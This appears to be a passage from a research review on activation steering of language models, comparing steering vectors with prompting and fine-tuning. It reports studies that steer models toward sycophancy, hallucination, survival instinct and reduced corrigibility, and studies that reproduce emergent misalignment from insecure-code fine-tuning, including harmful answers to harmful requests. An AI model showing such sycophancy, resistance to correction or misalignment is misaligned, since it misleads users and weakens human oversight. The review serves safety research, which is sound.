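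A forced choice can exaggerate how much steering controls a model because it leaves out everything else the model might say. Suppose a model gives the invented answer a probability of 0.1 per cent and the true one 0.3 per cent. If only those two options count, the invented answer scores 25 per cent. Steering that swaps the two probabilities raises the score to 75 per cent, but the model would still write something else in 99.6 per cent of cases.

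This matters most to developers who use steering as a prototype, because they want to know how a trained model would write. If a developer wants fewer invented facts, the negative vector seems to work on two-choice questions, with a gain that holds on new data and acceptable benchmark scores. The problem shows only in written answers, where the same setting raises hallucination from 1.86 to 2.08. The test could therefore lead the developer to train the model for a gain that real users would never see or, after reading the written answers, to give up on a change that training could make perfectly well.

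*SteerCheck* found that scoring answer choices and rating written answers led to different conclusions about steering in both models it compared. It used two prompts for each of 64 facts, one in which the user was wrong about the fact and one in which the user was right. A useful vector should make the model correct the first user without contradicting the second. On complete answer choices, the vector did this in Qwen3-14B, but it made DeepSeek-V2-Lite disagree with users whether they were right or wrong. When three people rated written answers, DeepSeek corrected wrong users 17 percentage points more often and did no worse with users who were right, while Qwen showed no clear improvement. Testing only answer choices with wrong users would have made the vector look successful in both models.

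The automatic grader in that study also failed its check against the human ratings. Its macro-F1 was 0.56, and the researchers had required 0.80. Raj didn't compare GPT-5.6 Sol with human graders, so small differences, such as the 0.11 between unsteered and positively steered refusal, should be read with some caution.

### Building and tuning on written text

Part of the gap may close if the vector comes from written answers. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had three models answer each prompt twice, once told to show the behaviour and once told to show its opposite, and built vectors from the results. They then ranked the layers by $d'$, the measure of separation described earlier. The best of the top three layers gave a median of 90 to 100 per cent of the improvement from the best of all 22 layers tried, depending on which tokens supplied the activations.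 On multiple-choice questions the figure was 97 per cent, with 15 steered runs instead of 110.

The method of choosing a layer also worked for free text. With longer answers, however, using the activations to predict whether steering had worked on a particular answer gave inconsistent results across behaviours and models. A tester can use $d'$ to shorten the layer search for free text, but still has to grade the answers.

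Tuning on one kind of writing and then steering another causes a similar problem. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, built vectors for 36 writing styles and tuned them on short general questions, such as how to improve at public speaking. They tried two layers and kept the strongest setting with an average coherence of at least 75 out of 100. When they used these settings for summaries and emails, many styles became much weaker. Writing in the second person and using headers transferred poorly in both models, while a tweet-like style became stronger. Some of the change may come from using a different grader and scale for the new tasks, and some from tuning on only five questions at a time. It is safest to tune on the task the developer cares about.

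Summaries also make invented facts easier to spot, because a reader can check them against the source. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered summaries in 13 models with up to 70 billion parameters. Steering controlled topic, sentiment and reading level, but strong steering damaged the text in two stages. First the models invented facts in line with the steering, such as happy events missing from the article when steered towards positive sentiment. At higher coefficients they repeated words associated with the vector. The invented facts are more dangerous for a tester than the repetition, since the text still reads well and a grader that checks only sentiment and fluency would give it the top score. Larger models withstood stronger steering, so a coefficient that ruins a small model's output may be acceptable in a large one.

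### Long answers and conversations

Long outputs can fail in ways that short answers don't reveal. In Raj's free-text test, Llama 3.1 didn't finish its answer within 4,096 tokens on 7 of 24 prompts with negative refusal steering and on 5 of 24 with positive hallucination steering. Raj left those prompts out of the grading under all three conditions, which keeps the comparison fair but makes the steered model look better than it was. Testers should report the share of unfinished answers next to the behaviour score.

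Damage can also build up over a conversation. Herbster and colleagues tested honesty in five-turn conversations and compassion in ten-turn ones. The fixed vector maintained the trait throughout, but the model repeated its own earlier sentences more than it did with the other methods, and in the compassion conversations it became less coherent from turn to turn. Bas and Novak measured the loss of coherence across 50 behaviours in single answers, so their result may understate the problem for a chat assistant.

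*One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) reports that in OLMo 3 7B, steering only the first few tokens kept most of the control over responses to harmful requests and preserved general ability better than steering throughout. In one example, steering only the last token of the prompt led the model to begin with "Sorry" and complete the refusal without further steering. Brief steering suits behaviours that the opening words largely decide. It's less clear whether it would suit a tone of voice, which the model has to maintain throughout the response.

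### When the model corrects itself

A model can also partly recover while the vector is still being applied. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* tested this by asking five models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering them towards something unrelated. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B answered a question about probability by discussing standing, sitting and lying down, wrote that it had made a mistake, and started again with a mostly sensible explanation. A separate model split each answer into attempts and graded them.

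Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4 per cent of its answers and improved in 3.8 per cent. The four smaller models improved in less than 1 per cent. Without steering, none of the models restarted in 7,892 trials. The figures include only explicit restarts, not answers that drifted back to the subject without comment.

The choice of layers weakens the comparison between models. The researchers picked layer 33 for the largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, after seeing results. They also tried two layers for Gemma-2-27B and kept the one with more recoveries. As a result, Llama-3.3-70B received the vector 41 per cent of the way through, while three of the four smaller models received it at about 60 per cent. This difference in depth could explain some of the difference that seems to come from model size.

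The model can evidently restart an answer just from reading its own off-topic text, without detecting the vector itself. When the researchers gave an unsteered Llama-3.3-70B the off-topic beginning of a steered answer, it restarted in 7 to 13.5 per cent of cases, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the steered model on the same prompts. The vector made restarts rarer and also less successful, with about half leading to a better answer, compared with about 95 per cent for the unsteered model.

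They also tested what kept the model on topic afterwards. Steered continuations scored 8.7 with no earlier text, 30.4 after ordinary on-topic text, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. The researchers conclude that on-topic text accounts for only about half of the recovery. However, they took the corrections from answers that had already improved, which biases the 54.5 upward, so on-topic text may account for a larger share.

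If the model recovers partway through an answer, an average over the whole answer mixes steered text with normal text. A recovery rate of 3.8 per cent would rarely change the conclusion of a quick test, and the vectors in that study pushed towards irrelevant subjects, which are easier to notice than a slightly more flattering tone. Instructions can make recovery much more common, though. Telling Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic raised the share of restarts from 7.4 to 31.7 per cent. Testers with a similar instruction in their system prompt should also run the test without it.

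Steering doesn't always wear off, either. *VERS* (2026) adds a vector at about 36 paragraph breaks in each answer from a reasoning model, to reduce expressions of doubt, and finds that the effect did not fade by the end. A tester could tell which of these patterns applies to a given behaviour by grading the first and last parts of each answer separately.

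## Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning on the same tasks

A steering vector is worth building only if a developer would learn more from it than from a prompt. Typing "don't flatter the user" above a conversation takes a minute and requires neither access to the model's activations nor a choice of layer. Several research groups have compared vectors, prompts and fine-tuning on the same tasks, and the best method depended heavily on how they built the vector and how much effort they put into the alternatives.

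### Llama 2 with system prompts

Panickssery and colleagues compared mean-difference vectors with system prompts, which are instructions placed before the conversation. For each behaviour, they wrote one prompt that asked Llama 2 13B Chat to show it and another that asked for the opposite. They steered at layer 13 with a coefficient of 1. The table gives the probability of the answer that shows the behaviour, averaged over 50 questions.

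| Behaviour | Neither | Prompt | Vector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI coordination | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Corrigibility | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Hallucination | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Immediate reward | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| Survival instinct | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Refusal | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

Adding the vector to the prompt raised the score for five of the seven behaviours. It didn't for sycophancy, where the vector cancelled the prompt's small gain, or for refusal. Used alone, the vector beat the prompt for four behaviours and lost to it for three. (The prompt for survival instinct told the model it was happy to be switched off, so a higher score in that row seems to mean a weaker survival instinct.)

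The vector had a clearer advantage for reducing a behaviour. Prompting the model never to refuse lowered refusal only from 0.78 to 0.74. Subtracting the vector lowered it to 0.56, and doing both lowered it to 0.41. Llama 2 Chat's safety training may have taught it to largely disregard such prompts.

The prompts were only one or two sentences long, and some were poor. The sycophancy prompt asked for an agreeable assistant that makes others feel good, rather than one that endorses the user's opinions. Panickssery and colleagues tried several prompts and acknowledge that better ones might exist. They see this as an advantage of steering, because a vector needs no hand-written prompt. But steering requires hundreds of contrast pairs and a layer sweep, so it isn't obvious which method takes more work.

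### Llama 2 with fine-tuning

To compare steering with fine-tuning, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on the same multiple-choice questions used to make the vectors. They trained one model towards each behaviour and one away from it. The models then answered 50 open questions per behaviour, and GPT-4 graded how strongly each answer showed the behaviour, out of 10. The table shows results for the models trained towards the behaviour.

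| Behaviour | Neither | Vector | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI coordination | 0.26 | 0.94 | 3.66 | 3.42 |
| Corrigibility | 2.82 | 4.70 | 6.49 | 7.28 |
| Hallucination | 3.28 | 3.84 | 5.12 | 5.80 |
| Immediate reward | 1.65 | 4.38 | 3.50 | 6.16 |
| Survival instinct | 4.75 | 5.66 | 8.86 | 8.80 |
| Sycophancy | 0.58 | 1.26 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Refusal | 4.62 | 4.62 | 5.34 | 4.42 |

Fine-tuning alone beat the vector alone for five behaviours. For corrigibility, hallucination and immediate reward, steering moved the fine-tuned models further in both directions. Adding the refusal vector to the model fine-tuned to refuse lowered its score from 5.34 to 4.42 instead of raising it. The same combination scored 0.99 on multiple-choice questions, so the problem appeared only in written answers.

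Training the model to be sycophantic removed sycophancy from its free-text answers. Panickssery and colleagues attribute this to the model failing to generalise from multiple-choice questions to free text. But the trained model chose the sycophantic option on only 44 per cent of held-out multiple-choice questions, so it hadn't learned the behaviour in that format either.

Training against hallucination lowered the multiple-choice score from 0.81 to 0.32 but raised hallucination in written answers from 3.28 to 3.96. Subtracting the vector from the original model lowered hallucination in written answers to 2.60. Steering clearly made better use of this data, but a developer who wanted fewer invented facts would train on written answers rather than multiple-choice letters. Panickssery and colleagues also trained for only one pass through the data and didn't tune the learning rate, so their results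 understate what fine-tuning can do.

### AxBench

The Llama 2 study covered seven behaviours and used prompts its researchers had written. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) made a much larger comparison. It tested steering at layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts for each layer, such as references to the Golden Gate Bridge. The model had to work the concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model wrote the prompt for each concept.

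A judge model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

$$S = \frac{3}{1/s_{\text{concept}} + 1/s_{\text{instruction}} + 1/s_{\text{fluency}}}$$

A fluent, relevant answer that only partly includes the concept scores 3/(1 + ½ + ½) = 1.5. If any of the three scores is zero, the overall score is zero. For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths, chose the one that scored best on five instructions, and reported its score on five others.

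| Model and layer | Prompting | LoReFT | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | ReFT-r1 | Mean difference | Sparse autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, layer 10 | 0.698 | 0.701 | 0.637 | 0.637 | 0.633 | 0.297 | 0.177 |
| 2B, layer 20 | 0.731 | 0.722 | 0.714 | 0.641 | 0.509 | 0.178 | 0.151 |
| 9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.777 | – | 0.602 | 0.630 | 0.322 | 0.191 |
| 9B, layer 31 | 1.072 | 0.764 | – | 0.580 | 0.401 | 0.158 | 0.140 |
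| Average | 0.894 | 0.741 | 0.676 | 0.615 | 0.543 | 0.239 | 0.165 |

LoReFT trains a small change to the activations, and Wu and colleagues class it as fine-tuning. ReFT-r1 trains a single steering direction. Wu and colleagues ran full fine-tuning on only 20 concepts per layer, and only on the smaller model.

Prompting scored highest on average, followed by fine-tuning and then the other methods. Its lead came entirely from the larger model, since LoReFT did about as well on the smaller one. Mean-difference vectors did very badly, averaging 0.239. Because the lowest possible score above zero is 1, at least three-quarters of their steered answers must have scored zero.

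Part of that failure comes from how Wu and colleagues built the vectors. GPT-4o mini wrote the texts that contained the concept, and the Gemma model being steered wrote the texts without it, usually in reply to different instructions, so the texts weren't contrast pairs. The difference between the averages therefore also reflects who wrote the texts and what they were about. Wu and colleagues also tried only two layers per model, and the earlier one scored 1.7 to 2 times as high as the later one. Testing more layers might have found a better one.

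The task also suits prompts, because models learn during training to follow requests such as "mention the Golden Gate Bridge". Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) suggest in *Steering LLMs?* that this can make the comparison seem unfair. They improved the scores of sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-9B by matching the features to the tags on Stack Exchange posts and choosing a strength for each one. The best results came close to Wu and colleagues' LoRA score but were still below prompting, which also improved with the simpler labels. They also found that the judge gave a zero for the topic to some answers that plainly contained it, so some of AxBench's zeros are probably mistakes.

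Fairness matters less to a developer choosing a prototype, who can use a prompt regardless of why it works. A more serious limitation is that AxBench is weak evidence about sycophancy or reluctance to accept correction, because these behaviours are unlike mentioning a bridge.

### Trained vectors that catch up with prompts

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, compared a model's activations with and without a steering prompt. They found that a prompt changes the activations of some tokens strongly and barely affects others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector to every token. They therefore let the strength depend on the activation:

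$$h' = h + c\,\max(0,\ w \cdot h + b)\,v$$

$w$, $b$ and $v$ are learned in training. If $w \cdot h + b$ is 3 for one token and −1 for another, the first receives $3c\,v$ and the second receives nothing. In the most successful version, training at every layer made the steered activations as close as possible to the prompted ones.

The table gives their results on the AxBench concepts for layer 20 of each model. They trained each method with two objectives, and the table shows the better result.

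| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference vector, one layer | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Trained fixed vector, one layer | 0.504 | 0.903 |
| Trained fixed vectors, all layers | 0.792 | 1.053 |
| Trained vectors with varying strength, all layers | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |

The best steering method now beats prompting on both models, although its answers on the smaller model were noticeably less relevant. The second row, a trained vector at a single layer, is more informative about the quick test. This vector is added in the same way as a mean-difference vector but scored almost three times as high, so much of the weakness of mean-difference steering on AxBench comes from the direction of the vector rather than the limits of adding a fixed vector.

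Heyman and Vandeputte also tested three traits closer to what developers want to prototype: sycophancy, hallucination and evil intent. They adjusted the steering strength until the steered answers were as coherent as the prompted ones, then compared average trait scores out of 100.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference vector, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
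| Trained vectors with varying strength, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

At equal coherence, the mean-difference vector's trait score was between a third and a half of prompting's. This is stronger evidence against the quick test than AxBench, because the traits are real behaviours and the vectors came from answers to the same questions under opposite instructions. Steering roughly matched prompting on misaligned traits in Bas and Novak's 50-behaviour comparison, but that comparison did not equalise coherence. When Heyman and Vandeputte lowered the required coherence to 80 out of 100, the vector's score rose to between 46.1 and 74.8.

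Prompting still outperformed steering on some formatting instructions. In Gemma-2-9B, compliance was 85.7 per cent with prompting and 71.9 per cent with the best steering method. Some instructions include a number, such as a request for two sections, and a single vector for "sections" can't specify how many. Combining a prompt with a trained vector at one layer raised compliance to 93.1 per cent.

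In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a vector together with its coefficient and added it only to the first two and last two tokens of the prompt. On AxBench, this scored higher than prompting on Gemma-2-2B (0.803 to 0.698) and Qwen2.5-32B (1.102 to 1.060), but lower on Gemma-2-9B (0.905 to 1.075). Prompting did much less harm to other abilities. On a condensed set of school maths problems, Qwen's accuracy was 97.0 per cent without steering, 93.4 with a prompt, 79.2 with the four-token vector and 6.9 with a trained vector at every token.

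*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports scores of 0.914 for LoRA on Gemma-2-2B and 0.867 for a small adapter that shifts activations. LoRA scored about 0.64 in Wu and colleagues' earlier tests, so the training settings may explain much of why fine-tuning originally ranked below prompting.

In *MetaSteer*, Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) trained adapters for the attention steps on a large pool of preferred and rejected answers. Their method beat prompting on AxBench in all six models tested, with Gemma-2-2B rising from 1.05 to 1.51. These figures are not comparable with the other AxBench scores, because they average each rating across answers before taking the harmonic mean, whereas the usual method takes the harmonic mean for each answer and then averages. If one answer is rated 2, 2, 2 and another 0, 2, 2, the usual method gives scores of 2 and 0, which average 1.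 Averaging the ratings first gives 1, 2, 2, with a harmonic mean of 1.5. A single set of adapters serves every concept, so the input still has to name the concept. This makes the method closer to training a model to follow such requests than to building a vector.

A quick test can't produce any of these gains. Bao and colleagues searched for suitable learning rates and starting values, then trained on 72 written examples per concept. For each trait, Heyman and Vandeputte generated 1,000 answers with prompts that encouraged it, then discarded the unsuccessful answers. Their best method therefore needs a prompt that already works, and a developer who has one can simply read the answers it produces.

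The AxBench ranking still holds for vectors built without training. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) compares methods on personality, sentiment and language features, at three levels of detail. Prompting scored about 3.0 throughout. A trained vector averaged between 2.25 and 2.43, and mean-difference vectors did worse. Steering could match or beat prompting only at the coarsest level, so a quick vector is more likely to work for a broad trait than for a detailed specification.

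### Reasons to steer when a prompt is available

The strength of a steering vector can be set numerically, whereas a prompt has to use words such as "slightly" or "very". *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) measured how strongly models sought a personal relationship with the user, on a ten-point scale. Each unit of steering raised the score by 2.39 points in a Llama model. Equivalent steps in the wording of a prompt raised it by 1.83 points in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.78 in GPT-4o. The researchers did not prompt Llama in the same way, so the difference may be due to the models as well as the method. A larger change per step also gives a wider range, but not necessarily finer control.

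Increasing a vector's strength doesn't always change behaviour smoothly. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes five traits of an AI agent. Autonomy and deference rose steadily with the coefficient until the model's output collapsed. Eagerness to use tools got worse at medium strengths, then jumped to a different pattern of behaviour. For persistence and risk calibration, stronger steering suppressed the model's usual behaviour without producing the intended one.

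The coefficient needed to match a prompt's effect can differ from one vector to another. *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (2026) compares vectors with texts meant to induce a mood in simulated survey respondents. For gratitude, the weakest steering had less effect than the text and the strongest had more. For a feeling of lacking control, even the weakest steering had more effect than the text. At the strongest setting, the scoring software could not read about a quarter of the answers. A tester who wants an effect of a particular size, such as "slightly more grateful", therefore has to calibrate each vector separately.

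Another reason to steer is that the model can see a prompt and may refuse it, treat it as role-play or weigh it against other instructions. Bao and colleagues added requirements to the user's message that ruled out the concept each method was meant to produce. Prompting held up worst, and trained vectors added at every token held up best. *One Token Can Be Enough* reports a similar advantage for steering when a request conflicts with a model's usual behaviour. Prompts worked well for sentiment, politeness and putting the final answer to a maths problem in a box, which the models seem inclined to do anyway. Steering worked better for leaving the box out and for refusing harmful requests.

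A prompt can also override a steering vector. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), steering had no observable effect on forced-choice answers at any coefficient when the prompt already described an extroverted character. Even without such a prompt, a model may not react naturally to steering. Llama-3.3-70B sometimes detected that its steered text was off-topic and started again.

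Steering has its clearest advantage in models that haven't been trained to follow instructions, such as GPT-2-XL. This advantage shrinks as models improve. On AxBench, prompting scored about 0.7 on the smaller Gemma model and about 1.07 on the larger one.

### The case for prompting first

For most behaviours, prototyping with a prompt takes less work and compute than steering. Trying ten wordings on 50 questions takes 500 runs, compared with 3,200 for the Llama 2 layer sweep, and prompting needs no contrast pairs or coefficient. Panickssery and colleagues' objection that good prompts take manual effort is now much weaker, because Wu and colleagues had a language model write their prompts. The prompted answers can also serve as training data if the developer decides to fine-tune the model.

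The strongest argument for steering over prompting is that a prompt tests whether the model will do something on request, while the developer may want to know how it behaves without being asked. A prompted model may exaggerate the behaviour or mention its instructions in the answer. A vector avoids both problems, but a mean-difference vector strong enough to match the prompt's effect often makes the text less coherent, which can be just as misleading.

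A developer can sensibly try several prompts first, then build a vector if the prompts fail, if the model appears to be playing a role, or if the developer needs intermediate strengths of the behaviour. The developer should grade the prompted and steered answers the same way and compare them at equal coherence. If the vector also produces the behaviour in this comparison, the behaviour doesn't depend on the model reading a request for it.

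## Whether a steered model foretells the trained one

A developer who uses steering as a prototype assumes that if adding a vector produces a behaviour, training towards that behaviour will produce a similar model, side effects included. A direct test would fix the vector, layer and coefficient, record how the steered model behaves, then train the original model towards the same behaviour and compare the two. It would cover many behaviours, because one match could be luck, and would measure side effects as well as the target behaviour.

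No published study appears to have fully tested whether a steered model predicts how the trained one will behave. In theory, small weight changes and small activation shifts can have nearly the same effect, but the weight changes made in training are rarely small. In Llama 2, Panickssery and colleagues' sycophancy vector made written answers more sycophantic, while fine-tuning on the same questions made them less so. Most of the other evidence comes from studies that ran only part of the test.

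### A forecast from the training data

In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing whether a steered model predicts the trained one. They tried to predict, before training, whether a dataset would give a model an unintended preference. People and language models had screened the examples, which looked unrelated to pandas or Ronald Reagan, but fine-tuning on them still changed the model's favourite animal or leader. To forecast the change, the researchers ran the model on the dataset before fine-tuning and averaged the last-token activations across examples. They added a multiple of this average at every layer while the model answered questions about its favourites. Then they fine-tuned the model on the same data.

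The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each target, in per cent.

| Target | Before training | Forecast by steering | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The forecast was close for pandas and the UK. It had the right direction for Reagan but missed nearly all of the change, and it had the wrong direction for New York. Fine-tuning on ordinary data also cut the New York figure, to 0.8 per cent, so the collapse was a general effect of training this model and had little to do with the biased examples. Injecting an average of the data did not predict this collapse.

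The forecasts were also not blind, because the researchers tried coefficients from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. If "best" means the largest rise, the method can never forecast a fall, because a coefficient of 0 always gives the original rate. If it means the closest match to the trained model, the forecaster needs that model first. The choice of coefficient matters. With an average of four Reagan examples, a coefficient of 2 gave 17.6 per cent and a coefficient of 3 gave zero, because the text had broken down.

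The method correctly forecast that unsafe answers would rise after training on each of the four datasets tested, but it ranked the two kinds of data in the wrong order. Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers 40.75 per cent of the time before training. The method forecast higher rates for two sets of ordinary instructions (47.3 and 52.1 per cent) than for two sets of code (45.1 and 44.9 per cent), yet training on either code dataset produced more unsafe answers than training on either instruction dataset. For one of the instruction datasets, subtracting the average raised the unsafe rate to 48.0 per cent, slightly more than adding it did, so the rise probably came from disturbing the model, whatever the direction.

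The forecast also saved only about 35 minutes of GPU time on the panda data: it took 449 seconds, compared with 2,519 for fine-tuning. When training is this quick, a developer can train the model and test it directly. The forecast would save more on a longer training run, but Wang and colleagues didn't try one.

Unlike a mean-difference vector, the injected average has nothing subtracted from it, so it contains everything typical of the dataset, including its topic and format. A vector built from contrast pairs might predict the trained model's behaviour better, or it might leave out the part of the data that causes the surprising behaviour.

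### Movement along a persona vector

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) starts from a short description of a trait, such as sycophancy, rather than from a dataset. An automated pipeline writes prompts that encourage the trait and prompts that discourage it. The model answers questions under both kinds of prompt, and a judge discards the answers that don't comply. The persona vector is the mean difference in activations between the two sets of remaining answers. The researchers steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with these vectors to choose a layer and to confirm that the vectors produced the traits.

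They then fine-tuned models on datasets meant to cause bad traits, some openly and some by accident. One contained only wrong answers to maths problems, and training on it made the model more sycophantic, more inclined to invent facts and more willing to express malice. For each trained model, they measured how far the average activation had moved along the vector:

$$m = \frac{(\bar h_{\text{trained}} - \bar h_{\text{original}}) \cdot v}{\|v\|}$$

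This movement correlated strongly with how much of the trait the model showed after training.

They also made a forecast before training, using a quantity they call the projection difference:

$$\Delta P = \frac{(\bar h_{\text{data}} - \bar h_{\text{own}}) \cdot v}{\|v\|}$$

Here $\bar h_{\text{data}}$ is the average activation over the answers in the dataset, and $\bar h_{\text{own}}$ is the average over the answers the model gives to the same prompts before training. If the dataset's answers average 5 along the sycophancy vector and the model's own answers average 2, the difference is 3 and the developer should expect training to make the model more sycophantic. If both average 5, training on the data would not change the model's sycophancy.

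To test whether projection difference could forecast a trait before training, the researchers sorted real conversations by this measure and trained separate models on high, random and low samples. Models trained on the high samples showed more of the trait than those trained on random ones, and models trained on the low samples usually showed less. The pattern held after the researchers used a language model to remove conversations that openly showed the trait.

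However, the researchers used the vector only to measure the data and never compared what a steered model wrote with what the trained model wrote, so they did not test whether steering predicts the result of training. The correlation shows that training which produces a trait tends to move activations along the trait's vector. The quick test relies on the converse, that moving activations along the vector gives a model like the trained one. This is a stronger claim, because training can move activations in other directions too. Suppose training shifts the average activation by (3, 4), and the persona vector points along the first axis. The movement along the vector is 3, and a dataset with a stronger form of the trait might give 6. The correlation could be perfect across datasets, yet steering by (3, 0) would leave out the second number, which accounts for 64 per cent of the squared length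 of the shift in this example. The steered model would then lack any side effects that depend on the second number.

### Vectors taken from fine-tuned models

Researchers can train a model first, then extract a steering vector from it to check how much a single direction captures. Much of this work concerns emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad data, such as code with security holes, makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects.

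In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models on insecure code. They ran each original model and its fine-tuned copy on the same 6,000 coding requests and averaged the difference between their activations. They then added three times this average to the original model's activations at a few layers (22 to 25 of 64 in Qwen3.5-27B), only while the model read the prompt and wrote its first few tokens.

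The table shows the share of harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark that each model answered coherently and harmfully. For the original models, this was 0 to 2.9 per cent. The last two columns show how much irrelevant code those harmful answers contained, scored from 0 to 100.

| Model | Fine-tuned | Steered | Stray code, fine-tuned | Stray code, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 19.8% | 23.3% | 40.3 | 11.4 |
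| Qwen3.5-9B | 13.4% | 19.8% | 40.5 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 11.5% | 18.2% | 44.4 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 21.7% | 57.5% | 5.9 | 4.2 |
| Gemma3-12B | 1.9% | 11.2% | 33.3 | 10.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.6% | 20.5% | 50.0 | 8.0 |

A vector from a narrow coding task reproduced the broad misbehaviour in all six models. Vectors from models fine-tuned on secure code did not produce a comparable rise in misbehaviour, so the effect doesn't come from fine-tuning in general. Vectors from bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports also reproduced the misbehaviour.

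The steered model would have misled a developer about how often the trained one would misbehave. In Llama, the steered model's rate of misbehaviour was about 32 times the trained model's. The rate also depended on the coefficient. In a separate sweep on Qwen3.5-27B, it was 0.3 per cent at a coefficient of 1, 37.4 per cent at 2.5, 12.8 per cent at 3 and zero at 5, where the text was incoherent. A coefficient of 1 is the natural choice for a forecast, because it adds exactly the average change that fine-tuning made at that layer, but it produced almost none of the misbehaviour, perhaps because fine-tuning acts at every layer and on every token.

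The side effects also differed. The fine-tuned models often put code into answers unrelated to programming, while the steered models did so much less. The figures for Gemma and Llama are based on only a handful of harmful answers from the fine-tuned models. Cao and colleagues also found requests that the fine-tuned model refused but the steered model answered. Averaging over many prompts seems to have kept the general disposition but removed some of the accompanying habits.

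A fixed vector can sometimes capture more of the effect of training. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, studied models that draw general conclusions from facts scattered through their training data. In many published cases, LoRA fine-tuning had essentially added a constant steering vector. Training such a vector from scratch, with the model's weights frozen, produced the same wide generalisation. All these vectors came from training, so the results don't show that contrast pairs would have found them beforehand.

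### Whether training follows the same route

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, extracted the directions before any fine-tuning. Nadaf ran each answer through Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the same speaker as cautious. The answer was identical both times, so the difference in activations reflected how the prompt described the speaker. Nadaf kept a small set of directions that were similar for four unrelated subjects.

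Adding these directions to the original model raised its share of misaligned answers to as much as 45.4 per cent, higher than a fine-tuned model's share in the same comparison. A random vector of equal length had no such effect. Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad data while removing the directions from the activations at every step. This reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing the same number of random directions changed nothing.

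This supports the quick test better than a vector taken from a trained model does, because training also depends on the directions that steer the original model. But removing those directions eliminated the narrow trained behaviour too, so the model may have learned little from the data at all. Nadaf tested only one model.

A direction might also steer a model well even if training makes no use of it. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) steers with features from a sparse autoencoder and picks the coefficient that gives the most misaligned answers while keeping incoherent answers to at most 10 per cent. A coefficient chosen this way shows how far a feature can push the model, which may be further than training on a given dataset would. The same steered model could accurately predict the effect of one training set but wrongly predict misalignment from another,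 so a developer has to know what the training data will look like before using a steering result as a forecast.

Taking a single training step is another possible shortcut. Nadaf computed how the first update on a dataset would change the model's preference for misaligned answers to 75 groups of prompts. The predicted change correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the actual change over as many as 375 steps. However, it mostly predicted which prompts are easy to shift with any training. The first step also distinguished insecure code from the same code presented as teaching material, but the written answers didn't.

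### How far the behaviour spreads

Side effects include the same behaviour turning up where nobody trained for it. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, compared how steering and fine-tuning spread unsafe advice. They trained five models on bad medical or sports advice, then measured the rate of unsafe answers on the trained subject, $p_{\text{in}}$, and on other subjects such as cooking or home repairs, $p_{\text{out}}$. The two rates followed a line after a transformation:

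$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

$\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 90 per cent becomes 1.28. A larger slope $\beta$ means the same gain on the trained subject brings a larger rise elsewhere.

When they trained all layers, changing the learning rate, the weight decay or the length of training mostly moved a model along one line. Changing which layers they trained altered the line's slope. The slope for predicting unsafe home-repair advice from unsafe medical advice was 0.63 when they updated only the first three layers and 0.37 when they updated only the last three. If both lines had an intercept of −1, a model that gave unsafe medical advice 90 per cent of the time would give unsafe repair advice 42 per cent of the time with the first slope and 30 per cent with the second.

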